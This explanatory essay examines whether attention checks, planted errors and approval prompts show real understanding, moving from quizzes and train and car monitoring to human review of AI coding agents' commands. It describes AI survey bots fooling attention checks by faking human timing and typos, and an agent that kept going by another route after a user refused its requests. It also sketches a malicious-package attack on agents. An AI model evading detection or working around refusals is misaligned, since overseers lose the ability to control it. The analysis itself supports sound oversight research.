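Quiz software can time each answer, and very short times reveal some of the guessing. Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong (2005) developed a measure of this for computer-based tests. They set a threshold for each question, below which nobody could plausibly have read it and worked out an answer. An answer that comes faster counts as a rapid guess. A person's "response time effort" is the share of questions on which they took at least the threshold time:

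RTE = (answers at or above the threshold) / (all questions)

If a learner answers 20 questions, five of them faster than a six-second threshold, her RTE is 15/20, or 0.75. Rapid guesses tend to be right about as often as chance would predict, which is good evidence that they are guesses. *Rapid‐guessing behavior* (Wise, 2017) reports that very short response times indicate disengagement in both high-stakes and low-stakes tests. People often guess in high-stakes tests because time is running out, whereas rapid guesses in low-stakes tests are more likely to appear throughout because the person isn't trying. Compliance quizzes seem closer to low-stakes tests, since many have no time limit and anyone who fails only has to try again.

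The measure works best on a first attempt, because someone who answers correctly in two seconds on the third attempt may be remembering that the answer was C. Slow answers show much less than fast ones. Nagy, Ulitzsch and Lindner (2023), in *The role of rapid guessing and test‐taking persistence in modelling test‐taking engagement*, point out that people who take longer are not necessarily engaged, so methods based on response time can miss some people who have stopped trying. The time a doctor spends on an alert has the same limitation.

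### Consent to medical research

Medical researchers have studied comprehension quizzes more thoroughly than anyone else. Before people join a trial, they are supposed to understand what it involves, including that chance decides which treatment they get, that the doctor may not know which one it is, and that it may be a placebo with no active drug. *Improving understanding of clinical trial procedures among low literacy populations*, from a trial in Malawi, describes general agreement that these ideas are hard to explain.

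Participants' impressions don't reliably show whether they have understood. *An evaluation of the process of informed consent* reports that participants were overwhelmingly positive about the experience, while research staff worried about how much participants had understood. It suggests asking people to explain the research in their own words.

James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel (2004) reviewed 42 trials of ways to improve research volunteers' understanding. Videos and other multimedia significantly improved understanding in three of 12 trials, better consent forms in six of 15, and longer discussions with staff in three of five. In "test/feedback", volunteers answered questions about the study, went over their mistakes and took the test again. All five trials of this method found a significant improvement.

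Flory and Emanuel were nevertheless unconvinced, because the trials may have measured memorization rather than understanding. Suppose a volunteer says that her doctor will choose her treatment. A nurse tells her that the correct answer is "by chance", and she gives that answer when she sees the question again. Her score has gone up, and she will outscore a control group that has never seen the question. But she may still believe that her doctor would step in if the other drug suited her better. The nurse could check by asking her what would happen if her doctor thought the new drug would suit her better. Flory and Emanuel concluded that one-to-one conversation seemed to be the most effective method available.

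Later reviews did not rank quizzes first either. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) covered 54 interventions from randomized trials, including quizzes, and found that enhanced consent forms and extended discussions were the most effective. A 2020 review, *Implementation of Electronic Informed Consent in Biomedical Research and Stakeholders’ Perspectives*, is more positive about quizzes and suggests that taking one before signing may stop people from agreeing at once without going through the material.

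Another good reply to the worry about memorization is that taking a test helps people learn. Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke (2006) had students read short passages about science. Some read a passage four times. Others read it once and then tried three times to write down what they remembered, with no feedback. Five minutes later, the re-readers recalled 83% of the ideas, compared with 71% for the students who had tested themselves. A week later, the students who had tested themselves recalled 61%, compared with 40% for the re-readers. The re-readers had also been more confident that they would remember the passage.

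So a quiz can help people learn, though they may not notice the benefit. But these students had to produce the ideas from memory, which is much harder than picking an option from a list. The experiment also measured recall, so it cannot show whether testing leads to understanding. Andrew Butler's (2010) experiments came closer to measuring understanding, because they required students to apply what they had learned to new questions. A week after studying, students who had repeatedly taken tests with feedback did better on these questions than students who had repeatedly re-read the material.

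Flory and Emanuel's objection is compatible with the testing effect, since a quiz can cause understanding without measuring it well. Researchers could separate real learning from memorized answers by giving new questions, some weeks later, to people who took the quiz and people who never did. A research nurse may reasonably care more about the teaching. If a volunteer finally understands on her third attempt that chance decides her treatment, the quiz has succeeded as teaching, though her third score alone wouldn't show it. A compliance course is less likely to have this benefit, because its feedback is often a line of text above a "retry" button, and nobody is there to notice that the learner has the wrong idea.

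### When software takes the quiz

So far, the person named on the certificate has at least answered the questions, but AI systems can now answer them instead. The clearest evidence comes from online surveys, which have long included attention checks to weed out careless respondents. For example, respondents may have to choose "strongly disagree" to show that they are reading, or solve a simple logic puzzle.

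For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that completed surveys by itself. It passed 99.8% of the checks in 6,000 trials, including "reverse shibboleth" questions meant to expose machines. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Bots Can Manipulate Online Polls, New Research Shows*, the software also adjusted its reading times to the education level of the person it was pretending to be, moved the mouse as a person would, and made and corrected typing errors. Response times don't help detect a respondent like this, because it can answer as slowly as the survey designer expects.

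Attentive people sometimes fail attention checks. If 95% of them pass a check that the software passes 99.8% of the time, a pass is very slight evidence that the respondent is a machine.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that AI could pose challenges for surveys, but argue that Westwood overstates the danger and treats separate risks as one. One of them works for Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study in which the researchers answered "not yet". Two of those researchers also work for Prolific, although Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher who studies survey data integrity, called the analysis "rigorous".

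Their evidence concerns how many people use AI in surveys, while Westwood's concerns what the software can do, and both may be right. Neither measures how often people use AI to complete compulsory courses, where the incentives are different. Someone who hands a survey to an AI system gives up some control over a small payment, whereas an employee who hands over a two-hour course saves two hours and has often taken the same course before.

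Browser agents, which are AI systems that read web pages, click and type on a user's behalf, can already do coursework. In October 2025 a developer posted a video of Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, working through an assignment on the course website Coursera. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, replied, "Absolutely don't do this." Such an agent can wait through a locked slide or a two-hour minimum, and it can answer scenario questions as well as questions about wording.

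A quiz becomes weaker evidence even if only a minority of users have an agent take it. The quiz in the first section had pass rates of 90% and 30%, which gave a likelihood ratio of 3. If a fifth of each group used an agent that always passes, the pass rates would be 92% and 44%, and the ratio would fall to about 2.1. If everyone used the agent, the ratio would be 1.

Identity checks do little about this. In the NMLS declaration, students promise not to share their login with "another individual", but a browser agent can work inside a session the student opened herself. Holding the quiz in a supervised room would keep the agent out, at some expense. An employer could instead pick a few people at random each month and ask them two or three of the scenario questions in person, without a screen, a few weeks after the course. The answers would also show how much they remembered.

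## Watching eyes and hands: drivers, train crews and radiologists

A quiz measures what someone knew on the day they took it. An organisation can monitor people directly to check whether they are paying attention while they work, as railways have done since the early twentieth century. Train drivers hold down pedals and cancel alarms. Newer cars measure the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel or follow the driver's eyes with a camera.

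### Pedals and horns

The simplest device is the dead man's pedal, which applies the brakes if the driver releases it, but a heavy object can also hold it down. In 2003 a driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, probably had a heart attack at the controls, and a commission of inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had kept the pedal down. The train derailed and seven people died. A vigilance device sounds an alarm at intervals and stops the train unless the driver responds, for instance by releasing the pedal and pressing it again. This stops the train if the driver is unconscious, but a driver can still respond while daydreaming.

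On British trains, the Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a horn in the cab if the next signal is red, yellow or double yellow. The driver has two or three seconds to press a button, or the emergency brakes come on. Pressing the button turns a small dial black and yellow, as a reminder that the signal called for caution.

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) report *Signal passed at danger and subsequent near miss at Didcot North junction* (2008) describes how this failed. In August 2007 an express was approaching a yellow signal, meaning the driver should be ready to stop at the next one. He had seen the yellow from a distance, but on earlier trips that signal had often changed to green as he approached. Two horns sounded six seconds apart. The first was for a speed restriction that did not apply to his route. The second was for the yellow signal, and he acknowledged that horn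 in less than a second. He passed the yellow signal at 68 mph without slowing down.

The next signal was red. An automatic system applied the brakes before the driver did, and the train stopped across a junction that another passenger train had cleared 13 seconds before his reached it. RAIB thought the most likely explanation was that he had lost focus and cancelled the warnings "by force of habit". The horn also sounds the same for a yellow signal as for a double yellow, so it did not contradict his belief that the signal was about to change.

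This driver had been qualified since 1972 and had scored 109 out of 120 in a rules exam the year before. None of his wrong answers related to the incident. His employer's driving booklet warned that repeatedly cancelling the horn could lead to "semi-automated responses".

McLeod, Walker and Mills surveyed 277 train drivers for *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, and 155 said they had cancelled a warning "automatically" at least once, most of them only a few times. The researchers also examined a small sample of data from a train's recorder. On seven of the 11 occasions when the horn sounded, the driver was already pressing the button, apparently because he had seen the equipment on the track ahead. So he was probably watching the track, but his button press was not a response to the horn, and it doesn't show that he had read the signal.

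The driver's next action can also be hard to interpret. He accelerated on five of the 11 occasions, which McLeod and colleagues say is usually legitimate. Drivers who have misread the signal also cancel the horn, so cancelling has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that the driver has understood the signal. Industry data from 1996 to 2002 suggest that trains most often passed red signals after the driver had correctly cancelled the warning but then failed to slow down.

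The automatic brakes that stopped the train at Didcot do not depend on the driver understanding anything. After the industry installed them between 2001 and 2004, the number of trains passing red signals fell by only 22%, but the estimated risk from such incidents fell by 86%. RAIB attributes much of the fall in risk to the brakes, along with better management of drivers and stronger trains.

Recorders in the cab help investigators after an accident, but they mostly show what a driver did. In June 2026 a train ran into the back of a stationary one near Bedford, killing its driver and injuring more than 160 people. The moving train's camera and recorder showed that it had passed a red signal at about 58 mph while accelerating, and that the driver first braked around ten seconds before the collision. Investigators had not explained why it passed the signal when they published an interim report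 in October, according to Black Cat Radio's *RAIB issues interim report into the train crash near Elstow* (2026).

### Nudging the wheel

Many cars can now steer themselves and control their speed on some roads, but still need a driver to supervise. A common way to check on the driver is to measure torque, the small turning force a hand exerts on the wheel. If the car detects none for a while, it displays a reminder, then sounds an alarm, and may eventually switch the automation off.

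Drivers soon learn what the sensor responds to. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes a driver who said they had sometimes forgotten "to do the nudging" while listening to music or talking on the phone, and the car had "kicked" them out. For this driver, nudging the wheel had become a separate chore, which a person can do during a phone call. Other drivers accidentally turned the automation off by nudging too hard. In 2018, American regulators told a company to stop selling a weight that clipped onto Tesla steering wheels and did the nudging for the driver.

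The sensor also prompts drivers who are already holding the wheel. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla for about a month. Roughly half of the reminders came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. As the weeks passed, reminders became more frequent but fewer of them escalated, which suggests that the drivers had learned how long they could ignore the reminders and how to stop them.

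Cameras are harder to fool. They estimate where the driver's head and eyes are pointing, and can detect closed eyes or a lowered head. But this is still a simple check. In the simulator experiment in *Adaptive automation*, the software recorded only whether the driver was looking at the monitor that showed the road, so a driver who looked at it while thinking about something else would pass. The software sometimes lost track of the eyes, more often with some drivers than with others.

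### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

Suppose the sensors work perfectly and the driver is watching the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such a driver would take over when the automation failed. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers used a car that drove itself very reliably. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to avoid.

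Reminders during the drive kept people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers who met the obstacle (28%) still hit it while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise did not prevent these crashes either.

According to Victor and colleagues, the drivers who crashed saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. They conclude that a key part of engagement is understanding the need to act, which a driver's eyes and hands don't show. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021) looked more closely at the 76 drivers and found that requiring hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded. All the drivers who crashed reported high trust that the car would avoid the obstacle.

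This is the clearest case in any field of people who were verifiably paying attention but misunderstood what they were overseeing. The drivers who crashed could presumably have described what was in front of them, but they were wrong about what the car would do next, and predicting that is part of understanding the car. If all 76 drivers had their eyes on the road, a gaze monitor would have passed the 21 who crashed as well as the 55 who did not, and its likelihood ratio would be 1.

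The rate on real roads could differ from 28%. With 76 drivers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 39%. Some drivers may have thought a garbage bag was harmless, or assumed that researchers would not let them hit anything dangerous. Trusting the car was also fairly reasonable after half an hour without a mistake, though supervisors of reliable systems have to work in that same situation.

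A newer simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), compared ordinary driving with automation that the driver had to supervise. It found no consistent difference in when people first looked at a hazard, but people using the automation acted later and came closer to a collision. Judged by their eye movements, drivers would have seemed about equally alert in both conditions.

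### The gorilla in the lung scan

The drivers on the test track probably knew there was an obstacle. People can also look straight at something and not notice it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness.

Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe demonstrated this with 24 experienced radiologists. Each searched five CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and an average of ten nodules. In the last scan, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five images. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that 20 of the 24 did not mention the gorilla, although they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images containing it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

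If the four radiologists who noticed the gorilla also looked directly at it, then 16 looked and only four of them noticed. Looking would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 (1 divided by 12/20) as a sign of noticing. Not looking would be much more informative, since all eight who never looked at the gorilla missed it.

Radiologists miss unexpected medical findings as well as gorillas, which they have no reason to look for. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, found five papers on radiology, and in some of them the unexpected object was a medical finding, such as a large breast mass. In *The invisible breast cancer* (2021), Lauren Williams and colleagues asked radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, and 66% missed a breast mass nine centimetres across. When they asked another group to look for a broader range of abnormalities, only 3% missed it. Neither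 experience nor the way radiologists searched the scan predicted who would miss the mass.

The instructions made far more difference than expertise did. An overseer who has been told to check an agent's commands for leaked passwords might read every line and still miss the deletion, and broader instructions could help her more than closer monitoring of her eyes. But broad instructions do not solve the problem entirely. In an experiment by Kristen Pammer and colleagues, described in *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, people judged whether road scenes were safe to drive in. One in ten did not report a child running toward the road, and more than half missed an adult or child standing close to it. They were looking for danger, but they saw each picture for only 1.5 seconds, so some may not have had time to find it.

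### What looking away shows

Monitoring is still useful. A driver who is looking at a phone cannot see the car ahead braking, however well she understands the automation. In a study that filmed the drivers of 100 ordinary cars for about a year, Sheila Klauer and colleagues (2006) found that looking away from the road for more than two seconds in total at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. This is good evidence for warning drivers who look away.

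Current rules focus on this kind of absence. European Union law has required new car models to warn distracted drivers since July 2024, and set July 2026 as the date for extending this to every new car. At 50 km/h or more, the system must warn a driver who looks down from the road for about three and a half seconds. Euro NCAP, which publishes car safety ratings, gives driver monitoring more weight in its 2026 tests and rewards systems that track the eyes and head continuously. It also tests whether the car recognises a driver who has fallen asleep or stopped responding.

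A car could meet all these requirements while its driver still expects it to brake for a stationary obstacle. Victor and colleagues recommend either designing automation that does not rely on the driver, as the railways did with automatic brakes, or making it unmistakable that the driver has to lead and share control. Their results indicate that a reminder to watch the road is not enough to make drivers understand that role.

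### From the road to the screen

An overseer approving an AI agent's commands faces some of the same difficulties. A morning of sensible commands builds the same expectation as 30 minutes of faultless driving, so she may look at a dangerous command and assume that the agent has allowed for the danger. If a webcam shows that she never looked at the command before pressing "approve", she almost certainly didn't review it. But footage of her looking at it is little better as evidence that she understood it than a driver's glance at the road is as evidence that he understood a hazard there.

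She usually has much more time to respond than the driver did. People on the test track had a few seconds to react to the obstacle, whereas an agent will usually wait while its overseer reads a file or asks a colleague. The 28% crash rate is therefore weak evidence of how often she would approve a bad command. But the driver could see the obstacle through the windscreen, while the fact that makes a command dangerous may not be on the overseer's screen.

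Eye tracking may also reveal more about reading than about driving, because text has an order and the software can check whether the overseer's eyes reached the important line. But people's eyes keep moving along the lines when their minds have wandered. Erik Reichle and colleagues (2010) recorded this in a small experiment with people reading a novel. During mindless reading, people's eyes rested longer on each point, and the time they rested there depended less on how common the words were. Software might detect some of this with enough text, but a one-line command provides very little data.

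Car makers can also compare what their monitors record with crashes, which are hard to miss. A bad approval may go unnoticed for months, for example if it led to the deletion of a file that nobody has needed yet, so an organisation that filmed its overseers would have much less to compare the footage with.

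## Planted errors and the approval of AI agents' actions

Instead of waiting for a bad approval to come to light, an organisation can insert a known mistake, called a planted error, into an overseer's ordinary work and record whether she stops it. The swapped digits in Gould and colleagues' copying task and the gorilla in the lung scan were both planted errors.

An overseer's approval rate on ordinary actions doesn't show how well she reviews them. If an agent proposes 97 sound commands and three bad ones, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them, and so does someone who rejects three at random. The organisation knows in advance that she should reject a planted error, so it can calculate her catch rate, the share of planted errors she stops.

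The catch rate is not enough, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. The organisation also has to record her false alarm rate, the share of sound items she wrongly rejects. For that it needs some items it knows to be sound, since an agent's real proposals may contain mistakes nobody has noticed. The reviewer must also be able to see the danger in a planted error from what is on her screen, or missing it would not show that she was careless. Approving a planted error must do no actual harm.

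### Guns that are not in the bag

The idea of planting errors is older than airport security. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* quotes the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. But airports have used it most. In threat image projection, software adds an X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, she examines the bag again without it.

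The American aviation regulator's early version had a library of nearly 2,400 pictures, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). When a screener missed one, the conveyor belt stopped and she received a message saying so. The European Union now requires extra training for screeners whose catch rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

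Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, checked whether these scores reflect the ability to find real weapons. They analysed 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of the 1,184 covert tests analysed. Screeners whose catch rate on projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

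This is the kind of independent check that Cronbach and Meehl had in mind, and few proof-of-attention requirements have passed one. But the evidence comes from a single airport, and screeners caught a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones, so a screener who scores 90% on the projected items will probably find fewer than 90% of real weapons. The system also kept no usable record of false alarms, because it counted all rejected bags together, including those with too much liquid. Buser and colleagues therefore couldn't distinguish screeners who were good at spotting weapons from those who simply rejected more bags.

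### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage search. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold (recounted in Chen and Howe, 2016, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*).

Experts have the same difficulty. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms into the ordinary work of breast-screening specialists, who missed 30% of the cancers. The specialists missed only 12% of the same cancers when they saw them in a set where cancer was common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a phone game about airport security spotted 92% of the items that appeared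 more than 1% of the time but only 27% of the rarest ones.

An overseer of a good coding agent works under similar conditions, since nearly everything the agent proposes is sound. As the agent improves, dangerous commands become rarer, and she may become more likely to miss each one. A test in which half the commands are dangerous would therefore overstate how reliably she catches them in ordinary work.

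### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest published test of this kind on an AI agent's actions. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action in place of the user and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps.

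To compare the classifier with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

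The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the other two numbers in this table follow:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had gone through both the classifier and a tester, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, perhaps because those commands were harder for everyone. On these figures, a person clicking through prompts would add very little protection as a second check.

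Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Habituation is the obvious explanation. CASRA's *Science Security Newsletter 19* (2018) reports a similar decline among airport screeners, whose catch rate on projected images starts to fall after about ten minutes under heavy workloads. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when each tester would see it. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts, they would be overrepresented in the late group, and part of the decline would come from that difference between the groups.

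The testers had little reason to care about a dangerous command. They weren't working on their own projects, and some may have judged, correctly, that nothing in the test environment was worth protecting. A developer with a week of unsaved work on her computer might check commands more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated are often more careful too, and a command unrelated to the task should have looked out of place.

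The trial is also weak evidence about any individual, because each person was given only one planted error. The catch rate for the whole group is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 16%. But that rate could arise because one tester in seven reads every prompt, or because all of them read only a seventh of their prompts. An employer would need to know which, because choosing better reviewers could solve the problem only in the first case.

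Anthropic sells the alternative to manual review and chose to publish this comparison while making that alternative the default. It reports no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier on these tasks, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It does report that about 10% of recent sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, but not how many of those blocks were mistakes. These problems weaken the comparison more than the finding about people, since 910 testers approved a dangerous command regardless of what the classifier did.

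Anthropic's evidence from real use points the same way. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

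### Commands and plans

Anthropic also reports that, outside the trial, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work, which is 13 times their rejection rate for permission prompts.

Anthropic takes the higher rejection rate for plans as a sign that users scrutinise them more closely than commands. That seems likely, since plans come up less often, are written in ordinary language and describe something the user has an opinion about. But users usually reject a plan because they want a different one, not because they spotted a danger. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands, in which case equal scrutiny would still produce more rejections. Finding out whether users scrutinise plans more closely would require planting errors in both.

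It matters because agent systems mostly ask people to approve single commands or calls, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found in a survey of 15 systems. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have switched the checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off, so the 97% describes only the prompts that still appear.

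### Unwilling to say no, or unable to tell

The two sets of figures give a rough estimate of how strongly an approval indicates that a command is safe. Users approve 97% of ordinary prompts, and the testers approved 86.4% of dangerous ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.12. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, about one approved command in 1,120 is dangerous. A rejection is more informative, because it was about 4.5 times as likely for a dangerous command (13.6%) as for an ordinary one (3%).

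This calculation combines trial data with production data. The testers and the users are different people doing different work, and some of the prompts that users rejected may have been bad. A trial that also recorded the testers' responses to commands known to be sound would give a better estimate.

A low catch rate can arise in two quite different ways. A reviewer may be unable to tell dangerous commands from sound ones, or she may be able to tell but have a habit of approving. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate these, treats each command as arousing some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, who rejects it if her suspicion passes a threshold. Dangerous commands arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages is called d′ ("d-prime"):

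d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(16%) is about −1 and z(2.3%) is about −2. If d′ is 0, the reviewer rejects sound and dangerous commands equally often, which means they can't tell them apart.

Suppose Ana and Ben each stop 16% of dangerous commands. An employer that measured only their catch rates would treat them the same. But Ana also rejects 16% of sound commands, so she isn't telling the two kinds apart at all (her d′ is 0), and asking her to be stricter would only make her reject more of everything. Ben rejects just one sound command in 1,000, which gives him a d′ of about 2.1. He tells them apart quite well but rejects a command only when he is nearly certain it is dangerous. If he lowered his threshold to the midpoint between the two groups,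 he would catch about 85% of dangerous commands and reject about 15% of sound ones. Ana needs training or a more informative screen, whereas Ben needs a reason to reject commands more often.

Anthropic's overall figures give a d′ of z(13.6%) − z(3%) = −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78, which means that reviewers were poor at telling sound commands from unsound ones. To match the classifier's 89% by becoming stricter, reviewers with this d′ would have to reject about two thirds of sound commands.

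Late in a session, when the catch rate is 5%, d′ is only 0.24. This doesn't show that tired testers lose the ability to recognise danger, because the 3% false alarm rate used to calculate it is an average over all prompts, and users may also reject fewer sound commands late in a session. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.5% by then, d′ would be 0.93, the same as the early catch rate of 17% gives with a 3% false alarm rate. The testers would then be just as able to recognise danger, but more reluctant to reject commands. We can't tell which happened without false alarm rates from the trial.

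Research on rare targets makes reluctance to report a problem a plausible part of the explanation. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. An overseer gets similar feedback each time she approves a command and nothing goes wrong. However, the studies mostly involved searching for objects in pictures, and judging a command also takes knowledge that searching for a letter doesn't.

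Other evidence suggests that many reviewers are also unable to judge the actions they review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains.

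Reluctance to reject an agent's request has causes besides habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or the need to keep moving, not growing trust in the agent. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit. After an experience like that, a developer who recognises a bad command may see little point in rejecting it.

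### Other tests of approval

No independent team seems to have repeated Anthropic's trial so far. Two studies with different designs found much higher catch rates.

The user study of approval screens described in the first section, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, also recorded responses to sound proposals, which made up half of the total, so we can calculate d′ for each screen. Besides the two screens already described, it tested two that added information without assembling it:

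| What the screen showed | Unsafe proposals caught | Sound proposals rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 |
| The same facts, assembled into an account of the consequences | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 |

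Better information seems to have helped people tell good actions from bad ones and made them more willing to reject actions. Twenty people used each screen, and the gap between the last two rows is small enough to be due to chance.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately stopped about 60% of these seven kinds of action, letting through 96 of 238. A group that relied on automated review stopped roughly 54%, so this study did not reproduce the advantage of software over people that Anthropic found.

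The difference between 14% and 60% is consistent with rare dangers being easier to miss, since seven of 18 actions were bad in Yan's study and only one prompt per session was bad in Anthropic's. The studies also differ in their participants, their prompts and what counted as a bad action, so rarity may explain only part of the difference.

Asking for approval less often did not by itself make people more careful. A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, yet the group stopped only about 40% of the actions that went too far. Most people had set most of their rules to "ask", and of the 148 actions that got through, people had approved 133 when asked.

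Published criticism of Anthropic's article has concentrated on the classifier. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but his response, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation that it resists attacks. His example is a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second package, which steals data. Each command would look like an ordinary part of running the tests, so a human reviewer would also struggle to spot the attack.

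Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is consistent with its trial if people look harder at a few important decisions than at hundreds of routine ones. The figures for plans suggest that they do, but the trial didn't test this.

### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose an employer wants to show that a reviewer catches more than 90% of dangerous commands. If her true catch rate were exactly 90%, she would catch n planted errors in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. The employer needs to plant enough errors to bring this probability below 5%, the conventional threshold. It is 5.2% for 28 errors and 4.7% for 29, so catching 29 planted errors without a miss supports the claim at 95% confidence.

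| Claim about the catch rate | Planted errors needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 |
| Above 90% | 29 |
| Above 95% | 59 |
| Above 99% | 299 |

If she misses one, the employer can continue the test, but it will need 46 planted errors in total to support the 90% claim. Even a reviewer who really catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching all 29.

A developer who answers 100 prompts a day, with one planted error in every hundred, would need nearly six working weeks to see 29 errors. An organisation with 29 reviewers could collect the same number in a day by giving each reviewer one error, but the result would describe the team as a whole, as Anthropic's does. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent and equally hard to spot. Catching 29 copies of the same deletion command would mostly show that the developer recognises that command.

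Ranking reviewers takes more data than this. At the airport, Buser and colleagues found that each screener needed about 100 projected images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than luck. They advise against sending someone for retraining based on a score that unreliable. Reaching 80% took an average of 214 images, and 90% took 481, more than most screeners saw in six months.

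### What a catch is worth

Approving a planted error is strong evidence that review failed on that occasion, provided the danger was plain from what the reviewer could see. It doesn't show whether she was absent, distracted, mistaken or afraid to say no.

Catching a planted error is weaker evidence of understanding. Many people know that commands containing "rm -rf" can delete things permanently, even if they can't tell what a particular command would delete. Suppose 95% of reviewers who understand such a command stop it, and so do 85% of those who only recognise "rm -rf". The likelihood ratio of a catch is then about 1.1. If the deletion is hidden in an ordinary-looking clean-up script that the reviewer can open, perhaps 70% of those who understand it will stop it and 5% of the others, a ratio of 14. These percentages are invented, but they show why an easy planted error has the same weakness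 as an easy quiz question, which is that people can pass without understanding. An employer could learn more by also asking the reviewer why she rejected the command.

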